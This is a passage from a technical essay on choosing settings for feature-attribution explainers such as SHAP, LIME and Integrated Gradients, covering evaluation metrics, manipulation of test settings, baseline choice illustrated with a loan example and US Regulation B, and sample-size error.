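As Sarpong and Commey note, the best-scoring attribution for a given distribution $\mu$ is a least-squares solution. With one feature it is

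$$\phi^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}[I^2]}$$

For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 1$, with Gaussian changes of standard deviation $s$, the numerator is $3s^2 + 3s^4$, so $\phi^* = 3 + 3s^2$. This is also SmoothGrad's target for this function at noise level $s$. Tuning SmoothGrad's noise level by minimising infidelity therefore selects the noise level used in the test.

Rawal and colleagues make the general argument that many quality scores favour one explainer and one neighbourhood width. These scores measure how well the attributions, used as the slopes of a linear function, reproduce the model's outputs at artificial points around the input. The linear function fitted to those same points does best on any such score, and that function is roughly LIME with a matching neighbourhood.

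Published tests require quite a few of these choices. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a variant of SHAP, lists 100 runs and subsets of six features for one faithfulness measure, with feature values replaced by either a fixed "black" value or uniform random values. Its stability measures also needed a number of samples and a noise level. None of these values is obviously wrong, but a reader would struggle to explain why the subsets have six features rather than four.

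However, *DeepFaith* (2025) reports a proof that a single explanation can be optimal on six faithfulness metrics at once. If the proof holds, disagreement between metrics may be less of a problem than it seems. The best explanation would still depend on the replacement value, since neither ranking of the toy applicant's features is best in both rows of the table.

### How much the test's settings matter

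The objection would matter little in practice if all reasonable test settings gave the same winner. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, checked this with three explainers: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the plain gradient (which they call saliency) and Kernel SHAP. They used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 1,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST and 100 photographs from ImageNet. LeNet, a small network, classified the first three sets, and ResNet18, a larger one, classified the photographs.

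They looked through the literature for test settings that researchers commonly use, and called these the feasible set:

- groups of 14, 28 or 56 pixels (112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet);
- Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blurring as the replacement;
- attributions normalised or not.

That makes 18 combinations per dataset. On MNIST, when uniform noise replaced the pixels, the plain gradient had the best (lowest) area at 20.23, followed by Kernel SHAP at 23.94 and LRP at 25.19. When Wickstrøm and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, LRP moved from last to first at 19.31, followed by the plain gradient at 22.96 and Kernel SHAP at 24.87.

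They also searched the feasible set for settings that would favour a chosen explainer over the other two. On the chest X-rays, they could make any of the three win:

| Test settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | Kernel SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explainer (common values) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

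Lower is better, and only comparisons within a row mean much. Wickstrøm and colleagues report even larger changes when they tuned the test for one explainer at a time, with the plain gradient's area on the X-rays falling from 23.28 to 4.23. Part of that drop is probably an artefact of the number of steps. A 784-pixel image gives 28 steps with groups of 28 pixels and 14 with groups of 56. The published areas look like sums over the steps, not averages, although some exceed 50, which is more than 28 probabilities could add up to. Changes in which explainer wins are better evidence, because all the explainers in a row are tested with the same number of steps.

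The search didn't always succeed. On ImageNet, the plain gradient ranked first under all the reported settings, although settings chosen to favour Kernel SHAP shrank the gap between the best and worst explainers to less than one point in 74.

Knowledge of the data rules out some of the test's settings but doesn't settle them all. Replacing pixels with black does little to a digit on a black background. Removing one or two pixels at a time can cause erratic changes in a network's output, while removing large groups gives a coarse curve. Whatever the replacement, an image with most of its pixels gone is unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in probability may reflect unfamiliarity instead of lost information. A tester can stop removing pixels as soon as the predicted class changes, but that stopping rule is another setting to choose.

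### Averaging over the test's settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose to use every test setting in the feasible set instead of picking one. For each test setting $a$ in the set $A$, they rank the $M$ explainers from 0 for the lowest area to $M-1$ for the highest. The Mean Resilience Rank of explainer $m$ is its average rank divided by $M$:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

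Across all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41, where lower is better. With three explainers the average score is always 0.33, so LRP and Kernel SHAP scored barely better than random ranks would give. The standard deviations were 0.14 for LRP and about 0.3 for the other two.

The same method could choose an explainer's settings. A LIME user could rank five kernel widths under all 18 test settings and keep the width with the best average. This protects against a tester who picks one convenient test setting. The problem of choosing settings remains, though, because someone still has to decide which test settings belong in the feasible set, and the average depends on that decision. If narrow kernels score better under small perturbations and wide kernels under large ones, the width chosen will depend on how many perturbations of each size the set contains.

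Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen feasible set could make manipulation easier. They also note that the ranks depend on which explainers are compared, that ranks from different tasks are not comparable, and that the computation grows quickly. Averaging can also hide strong results. In their ImageNet experiments, the plain gradient had the worst mean rank even though it had the best area with the common settings and in all three attempts at manipulation.

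### Scoring explanations with real data only

Rawal and colleagues try to avoid replacement values altogether. They start from three principles for any quality score. The score should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs ("local contextualization") or for different models ("model relativism"), and it should not depend on how the model behaves on artificial inputs unlike the real data ("on-manifold evaluation"). Deletion tests and infidelity generally violate the third principle.

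Their score, AXE, measures how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output. For each explained case, the program keeps only the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign. It then finds the $k$ cases in the dataset that are nearest on those features and predicts the model's decision from the decisions the model made for them. The score is the share of cases in which this prediction is right. AXE uses only real inputs, so it doesn't need to replace any feature values.

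Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to deceive explainers. These models base their decisions on race or sex for real cases, but use a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explainers attribute the decisions to that feature. The researchers wrote some explanations that named the true cause and others that named the harmless feature, then checked whether each score rated the true ones higher. AXE did so in all ten combinations of dataset and model. A score based on perturbing the most important features failed in three of the ten, and one based on perturbing the least important features failed in seven. In a separate comparison on neural networks, the two perturbation scores also ranked an explainer that returns random numbers surprisingly high.

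AXE reduces the regress but doesn't eliminate it, because it still needs values for $n$ and $k$ and a way of measuring distance between cases. Rawal and colleagues avoid choosing $n$ by averaging over all its possible values, and results for $k$ of 1, 3, 5 and 9 broadly agreed. That is much better than a test whose winner changes with the type of noise.

The larger difficulty is that AXE uses a fixed definition of importance, which counts a feature as important if it predicts the model's output among real cases, whether or not the model uses it. If a lender's model used only income, and postcode separated high earners from low earners perfectly, an explanation that attributed the decision to postcode could score as well as one that attributed it to income. AXE also cannot distinguish explanations that rank features alike. For example, the toy applicant's attributions put debt first with both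 the average-applicant baseline and the zero baseline, so AXE gives them the same score, even though they differ on whether the applicant's income helped.

### Automated selection

Several programs already choose settings by score. Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, present AutoXAI, which combines several scores into one:

$$A(q) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} w_j \cdot \text{sc}_j\bigl(m_j(q)\bigr)$$

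Each $m_j$ measures one of $c$ properties, $\text{sc}_j$ puts the result on a common scale, and the user supplies the weight $w_j$. The program searches for settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of those tried so far to choose the next.

In their example, a data scientist and a physician want to explain a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. They give robustness (similar patients should get similar explanations) a weight of 1, fidelity (measured by infidelity) a weight of 2, and brevity a weight of 0.5. After 25 rounds, LIME ranked above Kernel SHAP. The best LIME explanation showed one feature and scored 1.023. The best with three features scored 1.019, and the best with five scored 0.963.

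The published component scores show how much the ranking depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.45 on brevity instead of 0.5, the three-feature explanation would have scored higher than the one-feature explanation. With no weight on brevity, the order of all three explanations would have reversed. A physician would probably struggle to justify choosing 0.5 over 0.45. Cugny and colleagues warn that showing few features can hide a bias in the model, and they leave the final choice of length to the user.

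The search also treats different kinds of setting alike. The number of samples controls error, so raising it should only help, though this takes more computing time. But AutoXAI's three LIME explanations used 3,656, 8,782 and 5,392 samples, and the differences probably reflect random variation in the scores. The settings listed in the results don't include LIME's kernel width or SHAP's background dataset, which determine what question an explanation answers.

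*PnPXAI* (2025), a later program, tunes explainers for images, text and other data against similar scores, but leaves out any criterion that needs human judgement. *o-MEGA* (2025) searches over explainers and their settings together, including baselines, to explain a model that matches social media posts to claims. Some of its scores measure plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A search that uses these scores can choose a baseline because the resulting explanation looks right, even though the model may have relied on something else.

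### Attribution to training data

Training-data attribution, a neighbouring field, does have an external check. Its methods score the past cases a model learned from instead of the features of an input. For the lender, they would estimate how much each past loan contributed to this applicant's refusal. These methods also have settings, but the lender could test their scores by retraining the model without certain loans and checking whether the output changes by the predicted amount.

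The usual test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and train a new model on each. For every subset $A_j$, they add up the attributions $\tau$ of its members and compare the totals with the outputs of the retrained models:

$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation between } \Bigl\{\sum_{z \in A_j}\tau(z)\Bigr\} \text{ and } \bigl\{f_{A_j}(x)\bigr\}$$

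Removing loans from the training data requires no replacement values, because a program can train on fewer loans, but a trained model cannot run on fewer features. Retraining the lender's model without the debt column would not help, because it would produce a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied the settings of several such methods on digits, photographs and text, using 50 retrained models per experiment. Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. Raising the regularisation strength of one method from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its score. The best values did not transfer well. For example, attributions computed from the model after five rounds of training were best for a small network on digits but poor for a larger one on photographs.

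The check also showed why TRAK, a method that compresses gradients to save computation, had seemed to do worse when it compressed them less. Wang and colleagues found that less compression requires more regularisation, and that it gives better results when both settings are tuned.

Retraining is expensive, so they looked for a substitute for choosing the regularisation strength $\lambda$. From a theoretical analysis they derived a quantity that needs only the original model:

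$$\xi_\lambda = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\, t_3}}, \qquad t_k = g^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-k} F g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the model's fitted numbers, $F$ is a matrix that summarises the gradients of the training cases, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The value of $\xi_\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as $\lambda$ grows. The rule is to pick the $\lambda$ at which the average of $\xi_\lambda$ over some test cases is closest to 0.5. In six experiments, which varied the data, the model and how far the method compressed the gradients, the rule generally did much better than no regularisation and often came close to the best value.

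Wang and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked when they compared the results with retrained models, not because it follows from the theory. They report that 0.4 or 0.6 would do about as well. A score that takes little compute is a reasonable guide when researchers have calibrated it against a check that takes much more. No such check supports the scores for feature attribution.

### Choosing by how well people perform

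Another outside standard is whether explanations help people do their work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested this with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real online payments that were hard for a fraud model to classify. Half of the payments were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanations showed six features and came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an explainer for models made of decision trees.

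| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |

The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, without any help from the model. Their accuracy fell when they saw the score, and explanations seemed to recover some of that loss, but neither this improvement nor the differences in accuracy between explainers were statistically significant. The analysts decided significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with the other two explainers.

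User studies involve design choices too. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeat of the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. The repeat used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass difficult payments to a senior colleague, and replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. It found no evidence that explanations helped. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts lost 9.2% of possible revenue with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with explanations, differences well within the margin of error.

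This regress is easier to stop than the one for deletion tests, because most of the answers come from the workplace. The merchant knows its fraud rate and can estimate what a lost customer costs, but no comparable fact determines whether noise or blurring is the right way to remove a pixel.

But analysts' performance measures how useful an explanation is, not whether it is correct. The study checks the analysts' decisions against whether a payment was really fraudulent, never against what the model did. An explainer that always pointed to a mismatched delivery address might help analysts catch fraud even if the model ignored addresses. A perfectly faithful explanation might be useless if it reported a pattern that meant nothing to the analysts. Someone who only wants better decisions could reasonably accept the first kind of explainer, but an applicant who wants to know why a model refused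 them a loan could not.

User studies are also too imprecise and too slow for fine tuning. Jesus and colleagues planned their samples to detect differences of 15 percentage points, far more than a change of kernel width is likely to make. Comparing ten widths on 500 payments each, at 45 seconds per payment, would take analysts more than 60 hours. Jesus and colleagues chose their explainer settings without user tests. They kept the defaults for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. For LIME, they fixed the random seed and used 5,000 samples, after finding that only the number of samples improved its internal fidelity score.

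Martin and colleagues also tried a less expensive test that replaced the analysts with machine-learning models. For each explainer, they trained a model on 1,000 payments, using the same information the analysts saw, and tested it on 500 more. Like the analysts, these simulated users did no better with any of the explanations than without them, to within the margin of error. But on individual payments, they predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's own score did. Martin and colleagues recommend simulation for deciding which explainers to put in front of real users, and someone choosing settings could screen them the same way. Like the test with analysts, simulation measures only how much an explanation reveals about fraud, not how much it reveals about what the model did.

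## Choosing a baseline

Someone who wants to know what a model did cannot choose a baseline using quality scores or tests with users. They have to rely on arguments about what a baseline means, which are easiest to judge on a case small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by income + 2 × savings, with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 80. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 scores 60, so the lender refuses the loan. Because the score is linear, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in its usual form give each feature the same attribution:

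$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points per thousand dollars, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $b_i$ is the baseline's value.

| Baseline | Its income and savings | Its score | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all applicants | 70 and 15 | 100 | −30 | −10 |
| Average of applicants just above the cutoff | 45 and 20 | 85 | −5 | −20 |

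Income is the main reason for the refusal in one row, and savings in the other. Both rows are exact and involve no sampling or approximate integration, so more computation would return the same numbers.

Writing each row as a full sentence removes the conflict. The applicant scores 40 points below the average applicant, and 30 of those points come from income. The applicant also scores 25 points below people who narrowly passed, and 20 of those points come from savings. Sarpong and Commey list the choices behind an attribution and put the reference next to the question "Compared to what?" A baseline is wrong only if it fits a different question from the one the user meant to ask. Researchers have nevertheless proposed several general rules for picking one.

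### A neutral output

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero. Attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, so when $f(b)$ is about zero, a reader can treat them as shares of the output without considering the baseline. A black image usually meets this condition in image classifiers. For the lender, a baseline with a score of zero is an applicant with no income and no savings, and the attributions become +40 and +20. These add up to the applicant's score of 60 but don't explain why it is 20 points short.

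The lender could instead require a baseline with an output of 80, the border between approval and refusal. With $M$ features, this condition gives one equation for $M$ unknowns, so it fixes only the sum of the attributions. For example, someone with an income of 60 and savings of 10 scores 80, as does someone with an income of 40 and savings of 20. The applicant falls short of the first person only on income and of the second only on savings.

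Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can reduce a network's output for "elephant" to zero. The altered picture then passes the test, but attributions that use it as the baseline would partly reflect the microscope.

The rule is more useful when there are only a few candidates. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, compared two stand-ins for missing words in a language model. The padding token fills short texts up to a fixed length, and the mask token hides a word during training. For sequences of 25 tokens, the model's output was 0.05 with masks and 0.80 with padding, so they chose masks. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, neither close to zero. They also report better test results with the mask token, but their tests masked important words, apparently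 with the same token they used as the baseline.

A developer can also train the model to be neutral at a chosen baseline. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, trained networks to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. Their baseline was a blank molecule, with every feature set to zero. Each training batch of 99 examples held 33 real molecules, 33 blank ones labelled as binding and 33 blank ones labelled as not binding. For a blank molecule, the usual training loss is then proportional to

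$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of binding. The loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$, and the networks duly learned to output 0.5.

Training the network to give a neutral output for a blank molecule solves one problem, since a network that had never been trained on one could output almost anything for it. However, the same training would make nearly any input neutral, so neutrality can't be the reason for choosing the blank molecule. The extra examples also change the model, so this method can't explain decisions a model has already made. The points on the line between the blank molecule and a real one also remain unlike anything in the training data.

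McCloskey and colleagues still found this baseline useful. They had labelled the molecules by simple chemical rules, and the attributions sometimes fell on atoms irrelevant to the rule. In one case they altered the molecule around those atoms. The altered molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule on which the attributions had highlighted irrelevant atoms. This is good evidence that the blank baseline helps to find faults in these networks, though they didn't check whether another baseline would have done as well.

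### Absence of signal

To exclude cases like the altered microscope, Sundararajan and colleagues add a further condition: the baseline should contain no signal. They point out that an image of pure noise shows no objects, just as a black image doesn't, so the condition leaves at least two candidates. They note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, a reason based on appearance. For text, they recommend replacing each word's numerical representation with zeros. No real word has that representation, but they argue that training tends to shrink the representations of unimportant words towards zero.

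Absence is harder to represent in a table of measurements. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a health model that includes blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so zero doesn't represent a missing measurement. If a patient had a level of zero, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would give blood sugar no importance, as in the earlier heart-rate example.

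A zero baseline can also hide a reason for a loan refusal. Suppose an applicant with an income of 60 and no savings scores 60, which is 20 points short of approval. A zero baseline gives +60 to income and 0 to savings, so the explanation doesn't show that the lack of savings contributed to the refusal. With the average applicant as the baseline, the attributions are −10 for income and −30 for savings.

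In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) studied networks that tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from two benign kinds of lesion. They rejected a black baseline because melanomas are often dark. A dark lesion barely differs from black, so its pixels would get almost no credit, even if the network had relied on them. They used two kinds of random noise instead. Sundararajan and colleagues had used a black baseline for photographs of the retina, so the choice should depend on the kind of medical image.

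Every baseline gives zero attribution to a feature whose value matches it. An applicant with the average savings of 15 gets a zero for savings when compared with the average applicant, which is correct because savings explain none of the difference between them. Sturmfels and colleagues argue similarly that a baseline for images represents missing features, which should not count as important. The zero becomes a problem when the baseline value itself carries information that the model uses.

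Sturmfels and colleagues describe several ways around the problem for images:

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One colour | Give every pixel the same colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| Maximum distance | Move every pixel as far from its value as the range allows | The result still contains a lot of information about the original |
| Blur | Average each pixel with its surroundings | Fine detail gets more credit than smooth areas |
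| Noise | Draw pixels at random, or add random noise to the image | Some pixels match the original by accident |

In one comparison using deletion tests on 1,000 images, no baseline was best overall. Uniform noise and real training images mostly did best when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, but this circularity is expected when a test and a baseline use the same replacement. When the test removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines did about the same, and only slightly better than random attributions.

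They also warn against choosing the baseline whose picture looks best. To show why, they altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top-left corner revealed the correct label. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. Attributions with training images as the baseline highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, traced the digit and looked much more sensible. Margeloiu and colleagues judged their pictures by eye, partly by whether the highlighted area fell on the lesion, so their preferences are weak evidence about which baseline is right.

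### Realistic inputs

Another proposal is to use only baselines that could occur. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) want to explain why a classifier chose one class over a specific other class. In their example, a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas, the answer to "why apple and not orange?" should be colour, since both fruits are round. A black image is a poor baseline for this question because the output for "orange" stays near zero all the way from the black image to the apple, so the attributions contain almost no information about oranges.

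Their baseline is the nearest realistic example of the other class:

$$b^* = \arg\min_{b \in G_t} \|x - b\|$$

$G_t$ is the set of realistic inputs in the target class $t$. The nearest training image is often far from the input, so Shih and colleagues generate a new one. They train one network to turn images of apples into images of oranges, and a second to distinguish its outputs from real photographs. They also include the classifier under study in the training, so that it classifies the generated image as an orange. Four weights balance the goals that the image should look real, belong to the target class, be convertible back to the original and stay close to it.

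GANMEX makes the question more precise, but it replaces one setting with several, because someone must choose the target class, the four weights and the measure of distance. The measure of distance alone can reverse the explanation of a loan refusal. If we ignore realism and measure distance in dollars, the nearest passing point to the applicant is an income of 44 and savings of 18. The attributions are −4 for income and −16 for savings, so savings matter more. But a thousand dollars is a bigger step in savings than in income if savings vary less between people. If the standard deviation is 20 for income and 5 for savings, and the lender measures distance in standard deviations, the nearest passing point is an income of 56 and savings of 12. The attributions are then −16 for income and −4 for savings, so income matters more. Real people could easily have either set of finances, so requiring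 a realistic baseline doesn't settle which one to use.

### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is right, a user might average over a whole distribution $D$ of them:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(b)\bigr]$$

SHAP already does this with its background dataset, and a method called expected gradients does it for Integrated Gradients. Averaging works well against accidents. Any one noise image will match some pixels of the input by chance, but the matches fall in different places in each image and wash out. (A small sample or a k-means summary brings errors of its own, but these are separate from the choice of $D$.)

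Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether averaging merely postpones the problem, since the user now has to choose $D$. In the loan example it clearly does. Suppose a share $p$ of the weight goes to the average applicant and the rest to people just above the cutoff. The attributions are

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = -5 - 25p, \qquad \phi_{\text{savings}} = -20 + 10p$$

The attributions to income and savings are equal when the average applicant's weight is $p = 3/7$, or about 43%. Income's attribution is larger than that of savings above this weight and smaller below it. Nothing about the model makes one mixture a better choice than another.

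Averages can also hide effects. The applicant loses 20 points on savings when compared with someone who has savings of 20, and gains 20 when compared with someone who has none, so the average effect of savings is zero. Shih and colleagues raise a similar objection to averaging images. Objects appear in different places in different training pictures, so the average picture often resembles a single flat colour and, like any flat-colour baseline, can miss the importance of pixels close to that colour.

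Sturmfels and colleagues give an argument for using the training data as $D$. Anyone who trains a model assumes that new cases will resemble the training cases, so those cases are a natural guide to the values an unknown feature might take. The training data is probably the best general-purpose default, but it can still go wrong in lending. Lenders' training records often cover only people who received loans, because nobody knows whether the others would have repaid. A background drawn from those records compares a refused applicant with past borrowers, even if the user thinks the comparison is with applicants in general.

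### Two ways of filling in absent features

After choosing the comparison group, a SHAP user still has to pick one of the two ways of filling in absent features mentioned earlier. Marginal (or interventional) filling ignores the features already present, and conditional filling uses only cases that match them:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

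Here $X$ is a randomly drawn member of the group.

The difference is easiest to see in a model that ignores a feature. Suppose another lender's score equals the applicant's income. The average applicant again earns 70, but people with savings of 10 earn 54 on average, because people with lower savings tend to have lower incomes. The applicant still has an income of 40 and savings of 10.

| Features present | Average score, marginal filling | Average score, conditional filling |
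| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 | 70 |
| Income | 40 | 40 |
| Savings | 70 | 54 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

With marginal filling, income gets −30 and savings get 0. With conditional filling, savings lower the average by 16 if they are added before income and by nothing if they are added after it, so savings get −8 and income gets −22. Both results again add up to the gap of −30, and both are exact.

Marginal filling reflects the model's formula, which doesn't use savings, while conditional filling reflects how a feature is related to the output among real people, and those with low savings do tend to score lower. Researchers often describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The −8 for savings is misleading for someone who wants to know why the application was refused, because this applicant could double their savings without gaining a point.

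Critics of marginal filling usually object that it runs the model on impossible cases. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a refused applicant aged 35, in data that include both age and a "life stage" determined by age. Marginal filling can combine this applicant's age with an older person's life stage, which is impossible. Ordinary SHAP made life stage the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. When the paper allowed only combinations consistent with the data's rules, life stage dropped to exactly zero and age became the most important feature. The paper computed every value exactly, over all combinations and all background rows, so sampling error did not affect the results.

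They call the attribution to life stage an artefact, which is fair if the question is what matters among possible applicants, since life stage adds nothing once age is known. But the trained model may have used the life-stage column, and an auditor checking which columns it uses would then want the 0.23. Conditional filling also requires estimating how the absent features are distributed for every combination of present ones, and any error in those estimates carries over into the attributions.

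### The affected person's question

The most convincing reason to choose a baseline is that it fits what the person receiving the explanation wants to know. A loan applicant who asks how they differ from other applicants needs the average of all applicants as the baseline. If they ask why they narrowly missed out, the baseline should be the applicants who were barely approved, and if they ask why a neighbour got a loan, it should be that neighbour.

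But people rarely ask such precise questions. "Why was I refused?", for example, fits both rows of the first table. Even a clear question leaves details open. A lender that compares the applicant with people "just above the cutoff" has to decide whether that means scores up to 85 or up to 100, and a wider band moves the group closer to the average approved applicant.

Attributions can't answer some questions. An applicant who asks what to change needs to know that 20 more points would be enough, and that 20 more in income or 10 more in savings would provide them. The attributions of −5 and −20 add up to −25 because the comparison group scores 85, and they don't show which change is easier.

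### What US credit law accepts

US lenders face this ambiguity whenever they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to disclose the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the regulation in its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, and a lender that follows the commentary in good faith is protected from civil liability.

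The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score, but requires neither. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any method whose results are "substantially similar" to either is also acceptable. The amended version effective July 21, 2026 keeps this language. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a lawsuit filed on October 29, 2026 over the CFPB's removal or narrowing of three protections in the regulation.

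These are the two baselines of the loan example. The link to SHAP is exact for any score that adds up separate points for each factor, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$. With marginal filling and $K$ background rows, SHAP gives

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_i\bigl(b_i^{(k)}\bigr)$$

which is the applicant's points on factor $i$ minus the group's average points on it. The most negative attributions therefore pick out the same factors as the commentary's methods. For models in which features interact, a factor has no points of its own, and the commentary doesn't say how to judge whether results are similar enough.

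With only two factors, the lender would probably list both, and the choice of comparison group would hardly matter. It matters more when a model has dozens of features, because the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A feature could make the list with one group but not the other. The applicant might never find out, since the notice can just say "length of residence" without describing how or why it counted against them.

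The commentary is stricter about which features may appear, and requires that the reasons relate only to factors the system actually scored. This strongly favors marginal filling in these notices, because conditional filling could name savings as a reason for refusal even when the lender's model ignores savings.

### Whether any baseline will do

Every baseline gives a correct answer to some question, but the lender has to answer the applicant's question, and most baselines don't fit it. A zero baseline gives the refused applicant two positive attributions and so no reason for the refusal. A baseline with an income of 100 and savings of 0 has the same score as the average applicant, but it gives −60 to income and +20 to savings. That comparison would make sense only if the applicant had asked about people with high incomes and no savings.

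An answer can also be false once the question is fixed. Suppose a lender uses the average applicant as its baseline, then tells a refused applicant "you missed out on approval mainly because of your income, compared with people who narrowly passed". Anyone with the data could expose the mistake. Regulation B similarly accepts either of two comparison groups, and methods that give similar results, but not every group a lender might choose.

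The settings left after these exclusions form a defensible set, meaning those that a competent, disinterested analyst could accept for the purpose. For the refused applicant, the set contains at least the two comparison groups in the commentary. Income and savings both lowered the score whichever group is used, but the choice of group changes which reason comes first. A lender can tell the applicant that both lowered the score without choosing a group, but it can't put either reason first without saying whom it compared the applicant with.

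## Choosing the number of samples

Once a lender has chosen a comparison group and a way of filling in absent features, the number of samples affects only how closely SHAP approximates its target quantity. The same is true of LIME once its neighbourhood is fixed. A user can justify the number of samples by estimating the approximation error, just as a pollster can calculate a margin of error without knowing how everyone else will vote. This requires neither the exact value nor a "correct" explanation.

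### How fast the error shrinks

Suppose an explainer draws $n$ random samples, and each one gives an estimate of how much more one feature contributed than another. If these estimates have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100 samples, the standard error is 0.05. A true gap of 0.1 between the two features is then two standard errors, so the average will almost always put them in the right order. A gap one-tenth as large, 0.01, needs 100 times as many samples, or 10,000, to equal two standard errors.

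| Samples | Standard error | Chance of the wrong order, gap of 0.1 | Chance of the wrong order, gap of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.3% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | under 0.1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | under 0.1% | 2.3% |

The user doesn't know $\sigma$ or the gap in advance, but can estimate both from the samples. LIME and Kernel SHAP compute attributions by regression, but once the sample is large, their random error shrinks at the same rate as a plain average's. Kernel SHAP's error from sampling combinations disappears if the program runs every combination of features. The SHAP library's default of 2 × features + 2,048 samples covers every combination in models with up to eleven features, so raising it for those models has no effect.

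Some ways of sampling also reduce the error without extra model runs. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, which samples combinations of features in pairs, matching each combination with the one containing all the other features. They cite experiments in which pairing, together with a correction to the weights, matched the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP with 5% to 50% as many combinations. Neither change alters the quantity being estimated.

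### The built-in check in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients involves no random draws, so repeated runs give the same attributions even when too few steps make them wrong. The error is often visible because exact attributions add up to the change in output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Any discrepancy must therefore come from replacing the integral with a sum.

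Take $f(x) = x^2$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output changes by 1, and the gradient is $2x$. Their formula divides the line into $m$ steps and uses the gradient at the right-hand end of each:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} 2\,\frac{k}{m} = 1 + \frac{1}{m}$$

Ten steps give 1.1 and 100 steps give 1.01. The user can see that ten steps overshoot by 10%, and can add steps until the discrepancy is small enough. (Captum's default integration rule places its points differently and gets this example exactly right with a single step.)

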